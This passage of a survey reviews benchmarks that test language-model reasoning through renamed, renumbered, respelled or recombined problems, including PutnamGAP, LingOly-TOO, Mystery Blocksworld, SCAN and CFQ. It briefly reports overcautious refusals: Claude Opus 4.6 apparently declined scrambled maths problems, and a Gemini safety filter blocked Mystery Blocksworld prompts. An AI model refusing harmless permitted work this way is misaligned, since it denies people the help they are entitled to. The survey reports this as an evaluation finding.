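School word problems are now too easy to tell strong models apart. Yao and colleagues used competition problems instead. They could make templates from 37 of the 40 problems in the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), 24 of the 30 in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 25 of the 30 in the 2025 AIME. They generated up to five versions of each problem from its template.

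They report two scores. The loose score is the average accuracy over all versions. The strict score, which this report calls the all-correct score, counts a problem only if the model solves every version of it. Here are some of their results for models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Exam | Original problems | Average over versions | All versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | AMC 2023 | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
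| Light-R1-7B-DS | AIME 2024 | 40.8% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AMC 2023 | 100% | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2024 | 86.8% | 82.3% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2025 | 81.5% | 75.2% | 61.3% |
| o4-mini-high | AIME 2024 | 91.8% | 89.0% | 78.1% |
| o4-mini-high | AIME 2025 | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% |

The paper's headline figures, such as an average decline of 72.9% on AIME 2025, compare the all-correct score with ordinary accuracy on the originals. This exaggerates the effect of the new numbers, because getting five answers right is harder than getting one right even when the problem stays the same. For example, Light-R1-7B-DS's all-correct score on AIME 2024 is 17 points below its original score, but its average accuracy hardly changed. Comparing the original score with the average over versions is a better measure of the effect. By that measure, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B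 lost 14 points on the AMC problems, and the two strongest models in the table lost between 3 and 6 points on the AIME problems.

If memorised answers were the main cause, the gap should be bigger on the older exam, which has had more time to enter the training data. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini-high both had a bigger gap on the newer one. However, each exam has only 30 problems, so six points is about two problems, and a few templates with awkward numbers could have produced this result.

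Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their benchmark, PutnamGAP, is built from 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition for university students. About three quarters of them require a proof. Each problem has four versions with renamed variables and one with new numbers, which makes 6,306 problems including the originals.

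The four renamings use different kinds of names:

- a meaningful phrase, such as "populationDensity"
- a string of unrelated words, such as "walnutVioletTerrace"
- a misleading mathematical term, such as "primeFieldOrder" for an ordinary real number
- a random string, such as "xcQ7h2ZfRw9v"

All four are isomorphisms, since a program rejects any new name that already occurs in the problem. The misleading terms also add a distraction, so a solver may need more effort to ignore what they suggest.

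Changing the numbers in a proof problem takes more work, because there is no formula to recalculate. Hao and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 list the constants that could change, choose new values, rewrite the official solution with the same steps, and then write the matching question. Five separate runs of o3 all had to accept the result, twice in a row, and people checked a tenth of the problems. Even if the solution keeps the same steps, the new constants can make some of them harder, so these versions may not be isomorphic.

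Hao and colleagues tested 18 models. These are the results for five of them.

| Model | Original | Meaningful names | Random strings | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 75.2% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

Meaningful names made little difference to most models, but random strings lowered the scores of the four stronger models in the table by about five points each. Since the mathematics was unchanged, this drop is good evidence that names had some effect on the models. The reason is less clear. A model may lose a familiar cue, or it may miscopy a string like "xcQ7h2ZfRw9v" somewhere in a long proof. The strings may also have affected the grading, since a language model graded the proofs.

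Changing the numbers lowered scores far more, by 13 to 15 points for the four stronger models. GPT-4o lost only 3.4 points, but that was more than half of its original score. Memorisation is a plausible explanation, because books of Putnam solutions have been in print for decades. It is also plausible that the new problems are harder, or that they contain faults o3 failed to catch. Writing the new problems gave o3 no obvious advantage, since its score fell about as much as those of the other stronger models.

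### Editing a problem as a program

Human annotators made the GSM-Symbolic templates one at a time, which limited the benchmark to 100 templates. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) automated the process in *RE-IMAGINE* by starting from existing Python solutions to GSM8K problems. They kept a problem only if running its program gave the right answer and the constants in the program matched the numbers in the text. They could then edit the program, run it to get the new answer, and change the text to match.

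Take a problem about someone who sells eggs. The program subtracts the eggs eaten at breakfast and the eggs baked into muffins, then multiplies the rest by the price. Xu and colleagues made several kinds of edit to programs like this one, and the edits differ in what they preserve:

| Edit | Does it keep the structure? |
|---|---|
| Give the starting quantities new values | The steps stay the same, but the arithmetic changes |
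| Add a quantity that the answer does not depend on | The answer stays the same, but the solver has to recognise that the addition is irrelevant |
| Add a quantity that affects one of the existing ones | No, the calculation gains a step |
| Set one quantity to zero if another meets a condition | No, the calculation gains a condition |
| Append a sentence that overrides an earlier number | No, the solver has to revise a stated fact |

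The first edit resembles the new numbers in GSM-Symbolic, and the second resembles its extra clauses, like the one about the small kiwis. Most of the models, from the GPT, Llama and Phi families, got about 95% of the original questions right and lost roughly 10 points when only the values changed. Some of that loss is an artefact, because a manual check found that about 3% of the new questions were invalid. Xu and colleagues kept each new value the same sign and type as the old one (a whole number stayed whole), but this does not guarantee that the arithmetic is equally easy. The last three edits change the task itself and, as expected, lowered accuracy much further.

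Names in a program can also be changed without changing anything else. Xu and colleagues asked models to find a condition that stays true each time a loop in a program repeats. They added five useless variables to the program, with names like "junk_0", and then renamed them to resemble the real ones. Both versions do the same thing when run, but the models did worse on the second, so they had evidently been using the word "junk" as a hint. A human programmer would probably do the same, and the result shows only that names influenced the answers, not that the models couldn't follow the code.

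### Changing only the notation

Keeping the numbers the same removes the uncertainty about arithmetic. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 changes to the text of AIME 2024 and 2025 problems without altering the mathematics. A program can reverse every change exactly, and the prompt explains the rule for all but one, which inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives and needs no explanation.

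Some changes replace words using a key. For example, the prompt may define "most" to mean "least" and "antiprime" to mean "prime". Others reverse the order of the words, spell each word backwards, or alternate the words or letters of two problems and ask for the solution to the first. Still others arrange the letters in a grid, where the text may run around the edge of a rectangle or snake up and down the columns.

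Replacing words with a one-to-one key is an isomorphism in the sense used here. Rearranging letters preserves all the information, so the answer stays the same, but the model has to decode the text before it can start on the mathematics. Golikov and colleagues call the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper. The rule is simple, but most people would find it tedious to apply to a whole AIME problem.

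Averaged over all 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 53% for the open-weight model OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B and 47% for another, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. All the models handled replaced words fairly well, but the open-weight models did badly when the change broke words into separate letters. Two of them dropped to zero when the letters of two problems alternated. Language models process text in chunks that usually cover several letters, so scattering the letters turns familiar chunks into unfamiliar ones. Accuracy also depended on the direction of the text. On AIME 2024 problems whose text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% and Qwen3 16%. When the text ran back and forth along the columns, they scored 65% and about 1%.

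Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52% on average, about as much as that of the weak open-weight models, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues think its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. Refusals count as wrong answers, although they don't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

The large drops among open-weight models are also weak evidence about their mathematical ability. The score depends on the final answer, so a model that fails to decode the question gets the same zero as one that decodes it and then reasons badly. A control task that required only the decoded text would separate the two. Models could also run out of room, since an answer that reached 32,000 tokens (the chunks just mentioned) counted as wrong. Another experiment in the paper suggests a further cause. When the open-weight models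 solved several unaltered problems in a row, they did worse on the last one, so a lot of earlier working seems to hurt them, and decoding a scrambled problem produces such working too.

### Which models still show a gap

Whether models lose accuracy on altered problems depends on the difficulty of the problems as well as on the model. In 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini showed no drop on GSM-Symbolic's variants of school problems, while several small open-weight models from the same period did. On competition mathematics, even the strongest reasoning models of 2025 lost accuracy when the numbers changed, by a few points on the AIME and by 13 to 15 points on Putnam problems. Renaming alone lowered their accuracy much less.

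GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, handled most changes of notation, but small open-weight models did not. The Robust Reasoning Benchmark did not change the numbers, so its results don't show whether newer frontier models have also closed the larger gap that PutnamGAP found. None of these studies includes a model from the second half of 2026.

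## Replacing a familiar vocabulary with an unfamiliar one

Renaming the variables in a Putnam problem leaves almost all of its text unchanged, so a model may still recognise the problem and can still use prior knowledge of the subject. To remove both advantages, testers replace a task's whole vocabulary, or even the spelling of a language.

### How much has to change

In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) altered two famous logic puzzles, "Zebra" and "Einstein", whose solutions appear on many websites. The solver fills a five-by-five grid in which each row is a category, such as pets or drinks, using clues like "The dog owner drinks coffee". Beyer and Reed replaced the categories one at a time, for example turning drinks into hobbies, until none of the original five remained. They measured the share of cells that a model filled correctly, which would be 20% with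 random placement.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini solved the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly but did worse as more categories changed, ending close to 20%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still scored high with two new categories, but its score fell with more. A lightly renamed puzzle is a poor test because, with only one new category, a model that recalls the published grid can still fill four of the five rows.

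Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found a similar decline in Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a hand moves one block at a time to build the required stacks. Using the same 40 problems throughout, they replaced a growing share of the action and relation names with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, solved 27 problems with the original names, 25 with a quarter of them replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. The fall from 27 to 16 is probably real, but the sample is too small for the difference between 15 and 16 to mean anything.

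### Respelling a language

In a Linguistics Olympiad problem, school students are given words or sentences in a language they don't know, with English translations. They have to work out the rules and translate new examples. A model that can already translate the language doesn't need to work out the rules. GPT-5 can translate Welsh, for instance, so a Welsh problem hardly tests its reasoning.

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and respelled the foreign text by exchanging its letters. The grammar and the solution steps stay the same, but the words no longer match anything the model has read. The researchers also removed the names of the languages and any other hints about where people speak them.

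Exchanging letters at random would ruin the puzzle about Turkish suffixes, because the vowel in the suffix has to match the vowel before it. The table shows the suffix meaning "without" after a careful exchange and after a careless one.

| Original Turkish | Swap e with o and i with u | Swap only e with o |
|---|---|---|
| -siz after e or i | -suz after o or u | -siz after o or i |
| -suz after o or u | -siz after e or i | -suz after e or u |
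| -süz after ö or ü | no change | no change |
| -sız after a or ı | no change | no change |

The vowels e and i form a pair because speakers pronounce both with the tongue forward and the lips unrounded. The vowels o and u form another because speakers pronounce both with the tongue back and the lips rounded. The careful exchange moves whole pairs, so a solver can still notice that each suffix contains a vowel resembling the one before it. The careless exchange is also one-to-one, but it destroys this resemblance, which solvers need, so the pairing looks arbitrary.

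Experts therefore wrote a separate set of rules for every problem. Some letters can be swapped freely, while others must move in pairs or stay where they are. If a problem depends on the pairs p/b, t/d and k/g, there are six ways to rearrange the pairs, but 36 ways to shuffle p, t, k and b, d, g separately. Combinations that represent one sound, like the English "sh", count as a single letter. Khouja and colleagues also left unchanged any word whose resemblance to English helps the solver. In a problem about the language Taa, for example, many students had started by guessing that "bòkòsè" meant "box".

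The dataset has 6,995 short questions, drawn from the original problems and up to six respelled versions of each. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved the respelled problems. An answer counts only if it is exactly right, because a model can often get close by copying a word from the question. In one problem, "iguana" is "kahma" and "your iguana", addressed to several people, is "kahmanama". Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana", which looks nearly right but has the wrong form of "your" in the wrong place.

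### What LingOly-TOO found

The best score was about 0.59 on the original problems and 0.48, by GPT-5, on the respelled ones. Reasoning helped a lot with the new spellings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on them with its thinking mode on and 0.30 with it off. GPT-5's score ranged from 0.81 on the easiest problems to about 0.31 on the hardest.

To check whether the originals stood out, Khouja and colleagues built 500 mixed tests by picking one of the seven versions of each problem at random. Each model's score on the originals was consistently near the top of its scores on the mixed tests. The effects of individual respellings varied a good deal, though, and a few improved performance. When the researchers counted only the version of each question on which a model did worst, GPT-5's score fell to 0.29. Part of that fall is unavoidable, for the same reason that all-correct scores are lower than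 averages.

The drop may have occurred because the models had memorised answers to the published problems, because they knew the languages, or because the strange spelling made the text harder to work with. Khouja and colleagues ran several further tests relevant to these explanations.

The researchers also removed the examples needed to solve the problems, so that any correct answer had to come from knowledge, memory or luck. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. Llama 3.3 70B got 5% and 3%. When answers that are easy to guess, such as single digits, were excluded, GPT-4o got 7% of the originals and 1% of the respelled questions. For example, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh without any examples. The respelling therefore does remove an advantage unrelated to solving the problem.

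Models split respelled words, like scrambled text, into unfamiliar chunks of letters. Khouja and colleagues changed how Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, split the same text by putting a dash between every two letters or by forcing the model to read each letter separately.

| Spelling | Normal chunks | Dashes | Single letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Respelled | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

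Neither change helped, and the researchers concluded that chunking alone doesn't explain the drop. The evidence for this is weak because the model could barely solve the problems in any form. The gap between the two spellings also shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6 with dashes and 1.8 with single letters, as one would expect if familiar chunks had helped make the originals easier.

In a randomised trial, 172 people who spoke only English and had a university degree each tried one of six fairly easy problems. Half got the original spelling and half got a new one. They did not know the problems' languages, so respelling could not remove any such knowledge, but the average score was still lower on the respelled versions (16.0%) than on the originals (21.7%). After adjusting for which problem each person got, the difference was 5.8 percentage points (p = 0.059).

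This suggests that strange spelling by itself makes problems harder, but it's hard to be confident because only half the participants did better than guessing. Participants given respelled problems may also have put in less effort, since they tended to submit their answers sooner. On the same six problems, reasoning models also lost 5.8 points, and all the models together lost 8.6 points according to the main text, or 12.8 according to an appendix.

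The similar effect of respelling on reasoning models and people may be specific to these six problems. The researchers chose them partly because online translation would not help with them, so models probably knew little about the languages either. The drops were far larger for well-known languages, at about 59 points for a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and 57 for an Italian one. On the two hardest levels, the drop was significantly larger for languages with more speakers. Knowledge of the languages would explain that pattern better than a general difficulty with odd spelling, which would not depend on how widely a language is spoken.

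Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online, so no model could have memorised the answers. All four models they tested still did worse on the respelled versions.

| Model | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini (high) | 10% | 8% |

Memorised answers therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A model can know a language without having seen a particular puzzle about it, and that knowledge helps as much with a new puzzle as with an old one. However, five problems are too few to show how much of the drop comes from lost knowledge and how much from the added difficulty of unfamiliar spelling that the human trial suggested.

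### Mystery Blocksworld

Planning researchers disguised problems well before language models existed. Drew McDermott created a "Mystery" domain whose names hid what the problem was about. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to Blocksworld, replacing its names with either misleading words or random strings so that researchers could compare a model's results on the plain and disguised versions.

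Here is part of the misleading vocabulary.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up a block | attack an object |
| put down a block | succumb |
| stack a block on another | overcome |
| take a block off another | feast |
| the block has nothing on it | province |
| the block is on the table | planet |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand is holding the block | pain |

To reverse a stack of two blocks, you take the top block off, put it down, pick up the other block and stack it on the first. In Mystery Blocksworld, these four actions are called "feast", "succumb", "attack" and "overcome". The prompt states all the rules, for instance that "attack" requires "province", "planet" and "harmony" and results in "pain", so in principle the problem can be solved without knowing that the objects are blocks.

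*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a standard test of 600 problems, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) used it to test OpenAI's first reasoning models. A conventional planning program solved every problem in about 0.12 seconds, regardless of the names used. The results for language models follow.

| Model | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
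|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Among the ordinary models that Valmeekam and colleagues compared with o1, the best solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but none reached 5% with misleading words. o1-preview solved 52.8% of the misleading version, far more than the ordinary models but 45 points below its own score on the plain problems. It also took about twice as long on the misleading version. In a separate run with random strings and one solved example in the prompt, it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, a mistake it never made with the plain names.

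Some smaller reasoning models have the same weakness. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 81% on a set of 300 puzzles but only 8% on the disguised version. QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, did very well on both versions, but its successful solutions to the disguised puzzles were typically 15,000 to 20,000 tokens long.

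Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight planning domains and replaced all the names with random strings. An updated version of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026.

| Model | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, random strings |
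|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best conventional planner solved 234 tasks with either set of names. With meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of that total but used far more computation. The models that solved the most tasks also lost the smallest share of them when meaningless names replaced the familiar ones.

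### Games and proofs

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested models on 35 games, including chess and checkers, with the rules written as logical statements. In the main test of renaming, a model reads the rules and a sequence of five moves, then lists every fact that holds afterwards. The researchers replaced all the names with random strings, numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2") or unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest".

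They called the resulting decline mild and concluded that strong models can reason without familiar words. They judged the decline by a partial-overlap score, which divides the number of facts in both the correct list and the model's list by the number in either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.865 with the original names and between 0.822 and 0.898 with new ones. But a list can score high on this measure and still describe the wrong board position. If the correct list has 50 facts and a model lists 49 of them plus one wrong fact, it scores 49/51, or 0.96. The results look worse when measured by the share of completely correct lists.

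| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Even the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost between 9 and 21 points, though this was much less than GPT-OSS 120B lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro can clearly follow the rules of a game with unfamiliar names.

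*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) also tests this, using theorems from the Natural Number Game. Players of the game prove facts about whole numbers from a few axioms in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. Li scrambled names such as "add" and "succ" (for "successor") in the game's 68 theorems, replacing each character with probability λ^2.5, where λ is a noise level from 0 to 1. Only about 2% of characters change at a level of 0.2, so most names stay intact, while at a level of 1 the names are completely random. Every model tried each theorem five times at six levels.

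Accuracy varied significantly with the noise level for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Li reports that both did worse with scrambled names. The variation was not significant for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialised in proofs. Li concludes that these three kept the same accuracy, but this slightly overstates the result, because GPT-5's p-value was 0.086 and it may well have had a small drop that the test could not confirm. All five models took significantly longer on the scrambled theorems. Scrambling the names leaves the familiar structure of arithmetic in place, so a model might recognise it, although Li found no model that mentioned doing so.

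### Nonsense or misleading words

In the games, all four models gave the fewest completely correct answers with dictionary words. Świechowski and colleagues think the words' ordinary meanings interfered with the rules. Placeholders have no such meanings but look alike, so a model can easily confuse "term17" with "term71". Random strings are easier to tell apart, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama did better with them than with placeholders. The other two models did about equally well with both.

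The order was reversed on Mystery Blocksworld, where o1-preview scored 15 points higher with misleading words than with random strings. This doesn't show that random strings are harder, because the two versions differed in other ways. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote the random-string version in a formal planning language and the misleading-word version in English sentences. The misleading words had also been public for some time, and the researchers introduced the random strings because they worried that o1 might have seen those words in training.

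Li noticed that accuracy was sometimes lower with partly scrambled names than with completely scrambled ones, and suggests that the remaining traces of meaning distract the model.

Misleading words can cause failures unrelated to reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no answer on Mystery Blocksworld because a safety filter flagged the text as possibly dangerous, according to the log in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). Words like "attack" and "pain" probably triggered the filter.

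Nonsense names are better than misleading words for testing whether a model can manage without background knowledge. They should be short and easy to tell apart, so that copying errors don't add to the drop in performance. Misleading words test whether a model can follow stated rules when the words suggest something else. This is harder, and people find it hard too, so a failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the rule.

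### Why the size of the drop differs

The studies disagree partly because meaningful names help more in some of the original tasks than in others. Someone who knows Finnish can answer a Finnish puzzle without solving it, but someone who knows what a block is still has to find a plan. This would explain why models of GPT-5's generation did much worse on puzzles in well-known languages when the vocabulary was replaced, while some of them did only slightly worse on planning tasks, where the prompt states every rule.

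A model may also recognise a task despite the new vocabulary. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the eight planning domains behind the random strings, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban. If recognition explained its high score, the score should have fallen more in the other four domains. The number of tasks it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is good evidence that the model can plan with unfamiliar symbols, although it may have recognised other domains without saying so in its reasoning.

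The loss also depends on the length of the task. In the games, Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss from placeholder names grew from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 points after ten. A small extra risk of confusing two symbols at each step would have this effect. If a model's success rate per step falls from 99% to 97%, its chance of getting ten steps right falls from 90% to 74%. Accuracy on a long task can therefore drop a lot even when the model applies each rule almost as well as before.

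Finally, models can make up for missing meanings by reasoning for longer, if their token limit allows it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on the planning tasks with random names and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. With a lower limit, the same model will show a larger drop in accuracy. The reasoning models that kept their accuracy on Li's theorems also needed more time, so accuracy alone understates the effect of unfamiliar names.

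## Recombining the parts of a task

Recombination keeps the familiar words and changes how they are combined, as in the step from "John loves Mary" to "Mary loves John". A new vocabulary instead tests whether a model can do a task without the familiar words.

### Building a recombination grid

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can apply any modifier to any verb in simple movement commands. The test takes five steps:

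1. List the parts and the roles they can fill. Here "walk", "run" and "jump" can be the verb, and "twice", "thrice" and "left" can be the modifier.
2. Make a grid with a row for each verb and a column for each modifier, and work out the answer for every cell.
3. Use control tasks to check that the model knows each part. It should answer "walk" with WALK, for example, and get each modifier right with at least one verb.
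4. Withhold some cells, but make sure that every verb and every modifier still appears in others. The model sees the remaining cells, either in training or as examples in its prompt.
5. Compare the model's accuracy on the withheld combinations with its accuracy on the familiar ones.

| | alone | twice | thrice | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | *withheld* | WALK WALK WALK | LTURN WALK |
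| run | RUN | RUN RUN | *withheld* | LTURN RUN |
| jump | JUMP | JUMP JUMP | JUMP JUMP JUMP | *withheld* |

The model has already seen the answers to the familiar combinations, so it could copy them. A fairer comparison puts both kinds of combination into longer commands that are all new, such as "run twice and jump" (familiar combination) and "walk twice and jump" (withheld combination). Some combinations may also be harder than others for reasons unrelated to novelty. The tester can deal with this by running the test three times, withholding a different diagonal of the grid each time, so that each of the nine combinations is withheld once and familiar twice.

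Comparisons within a column are the cleanest because the commands are isomorphic variants. Swapping the verbs turns "run twice" into "walk twice" and RUN RUN into WALK WALK. Commands within a row are not isomorphic, since no replacement of symbols turns the two actions of "walk twice" into the three actions of "walk thrice".

### Swapping parts, combining skills and adding length

Researchers use the word "recombination" for at least three changes, and only one of them preserves the structure of a task.

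A tester can swap parts among roles while keeping the size and form of the task fixed, such as by replacing "run twice" with "walk twice". A tester can also combine skills in a new structure. For example, a model that can handle "walk left" and "walk twice" can be tested on "walk left twice", which also requires determining which modifier applies first. A third option is to make the task longer, for instance by joining ten commands when the model's earlier examples joined at most two. The ability to handle ever longer or more deeply nested cases is called productivity.

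Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished productivity from systematicity. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) explain why the argument from systematicity is stronger. The argument from productivity assumes that a mind has no upper limit on what it can think, which nobody has observed, whereas the argument from systematicity needs only the observation that nobody's abilities consist of isolated pieces. A model that treats all names and verbs alike in short commands but fails on very long ones would be systematic but not very productive.

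Changing a task's structure or making it longer doesn't produce an isomorphic variant, because the new task requires steps that the original did not. A lower score on the new task may mean that the model cannot recombine what it knows, or only that the task is harder.

### SCAN and CFQ

The commands in the grid come from SCAN, a test that Lake and Baroni (2017) created in *Generalization without Systematicity* for the neural networks of the time. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. The researchers trained small recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on part of the set and tested them on the rest. They chose the withheld part in several ways.

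| Withheld commands | What changes | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | Familiar pieces in new pairings | 99.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | Parts swapped | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | Parts swapped | 1.2% |
| All that require 24 or more actions | Length | 20.8% |

The result for "jump" became a standard example of unsystematic behaviour. The training data contained "jump" on its own many times, along with every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". Each withheld command therefore had isomorphic counterparts in training, but the networks got almost none of the withheld commands right. They did much better with "turn left", probably because the action LTURN also occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred in only one answer.

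A learner that has met "jump" only in isolation arguably has no reason to think it behaves like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 different commands added, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it rose to 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but they needed many examples of a pattern for which a learner using a rule would need only one or two. They also made odd mistakes. One network that did well on "turn left" overall failed on "jump right and turn left", even though it handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly.

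A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), addressed the objection more directly by withholding some arrangements of well-practised words, such as "jump around right", from training. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the follow-up found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the SCAN benchmark does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

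In SCAN, the researchers picked the withheld combinations by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) chose them by calculation. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which a model must translate into database queries. A program builds each question from a set of 443 rules and records which ones it used. Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. They want the training and test sets to contain the same atoms equally often but very different compounds.

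In their small illustration, the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The words and question forms are all familiar, but each form now goes with the other verb.

They measure how much two sets differ with the formula

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α),

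where pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which penalises any mismatch in frequency. For compounds it is 0.1, so that what matters most is whether a combination occurred in training at all. Take a compound that makes up 1% of the training set and 50% of the test set. If it were equally common in both, it would add 0.5 to the sum. With α = 0.1 it still adds 0.34, because the model has at least seen it, but with α = 0.5 it adds only 0.07.

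Three types of network trained from scratch scored between 97% and 99% when the test questions were a random sample. When Keysers and colleagues made the compounds as different as possible (a divergence of about 0.7) while keeping the atoms nearly the same (at most 0.02), average scores fell to between 15% and 19%. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%.

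This is good evidence that a random test set is a poor measure of recombination. However, the low scores reflect changes in structure and length as well as the swapping of parts, because some compounds are large pieces of structure and the test questions were somewhat longer on average than the training questions.

### The dispute over Lake and Baroni's 2023 model

Six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that a standard network could be systematic after all, and that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on 100,000 tiny artificial languages instead of one. For each language, the network receives some commands with their answers and must answer new commands. Words change meaning from one language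 to the next, so memorising their meanings doesn't help.

The main test used a language of nonsense words. Four of them stood for colours, and three worked like functions, which can be translated as follows:

- "red thrice" gives red red red
- "red surround blue" gives red blue red
- "red after blue" gives blue red

One colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, as "jump" did in SCAN, and the new commands combined it with the functions. The network from the best of ten training runs answered every test command correctly when it gave its most likely answer. The 25 people who took the same test got 80.7% right. On SCAN's "jump" test, the method reduced the error rate from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%, but it still got every answer on SCAN's length test wrong. Lake and Baroni argue that length is a matter of productivity, which is largely distinct from systematicity. That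 is fair given what the two words mean.

Woydt and colleagues doubted that the languages used to check the model were new to it. Ignoring which word names which colour or function, 179 of the 200 validation languages had a combination of functions that already occurred in the training languages. The model could therefore have memorised how each combination behaves and just looked up the new labels. This objection doesn't apply to the language used to compare the model with people, because Lake and Baroni had excluded it from training under any renaming. But Woydt and colleagues also reran the model on the validation languages, and on the three where it did worst, it got only 41%, 52% and 54% of the commands right.

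Goodale and Mascarenhas reused the language that people had been tested on and changed only the commands. They generated 100 random commands and tested the model on each one with every assignment of words to colours. The model got 51 of the commands right under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

They looked closely at one command. If blue is an ordinary colour and yellow is the colour seen only in isolation, the command is "blue surround yellow after yellow thrice". The model had solved "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", which differs by one word, but it got the new command right in 1,993 of 4,320 cases (46%). The new command also has a second, unintended reading, and accepting that answer too raises the score to 70%.

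The 4,320 cases differ only in their labels, so they are strictly isomorphic, and a model that used the rules would solve all of them or none. Instead, accuracy was 62% when the isolated colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

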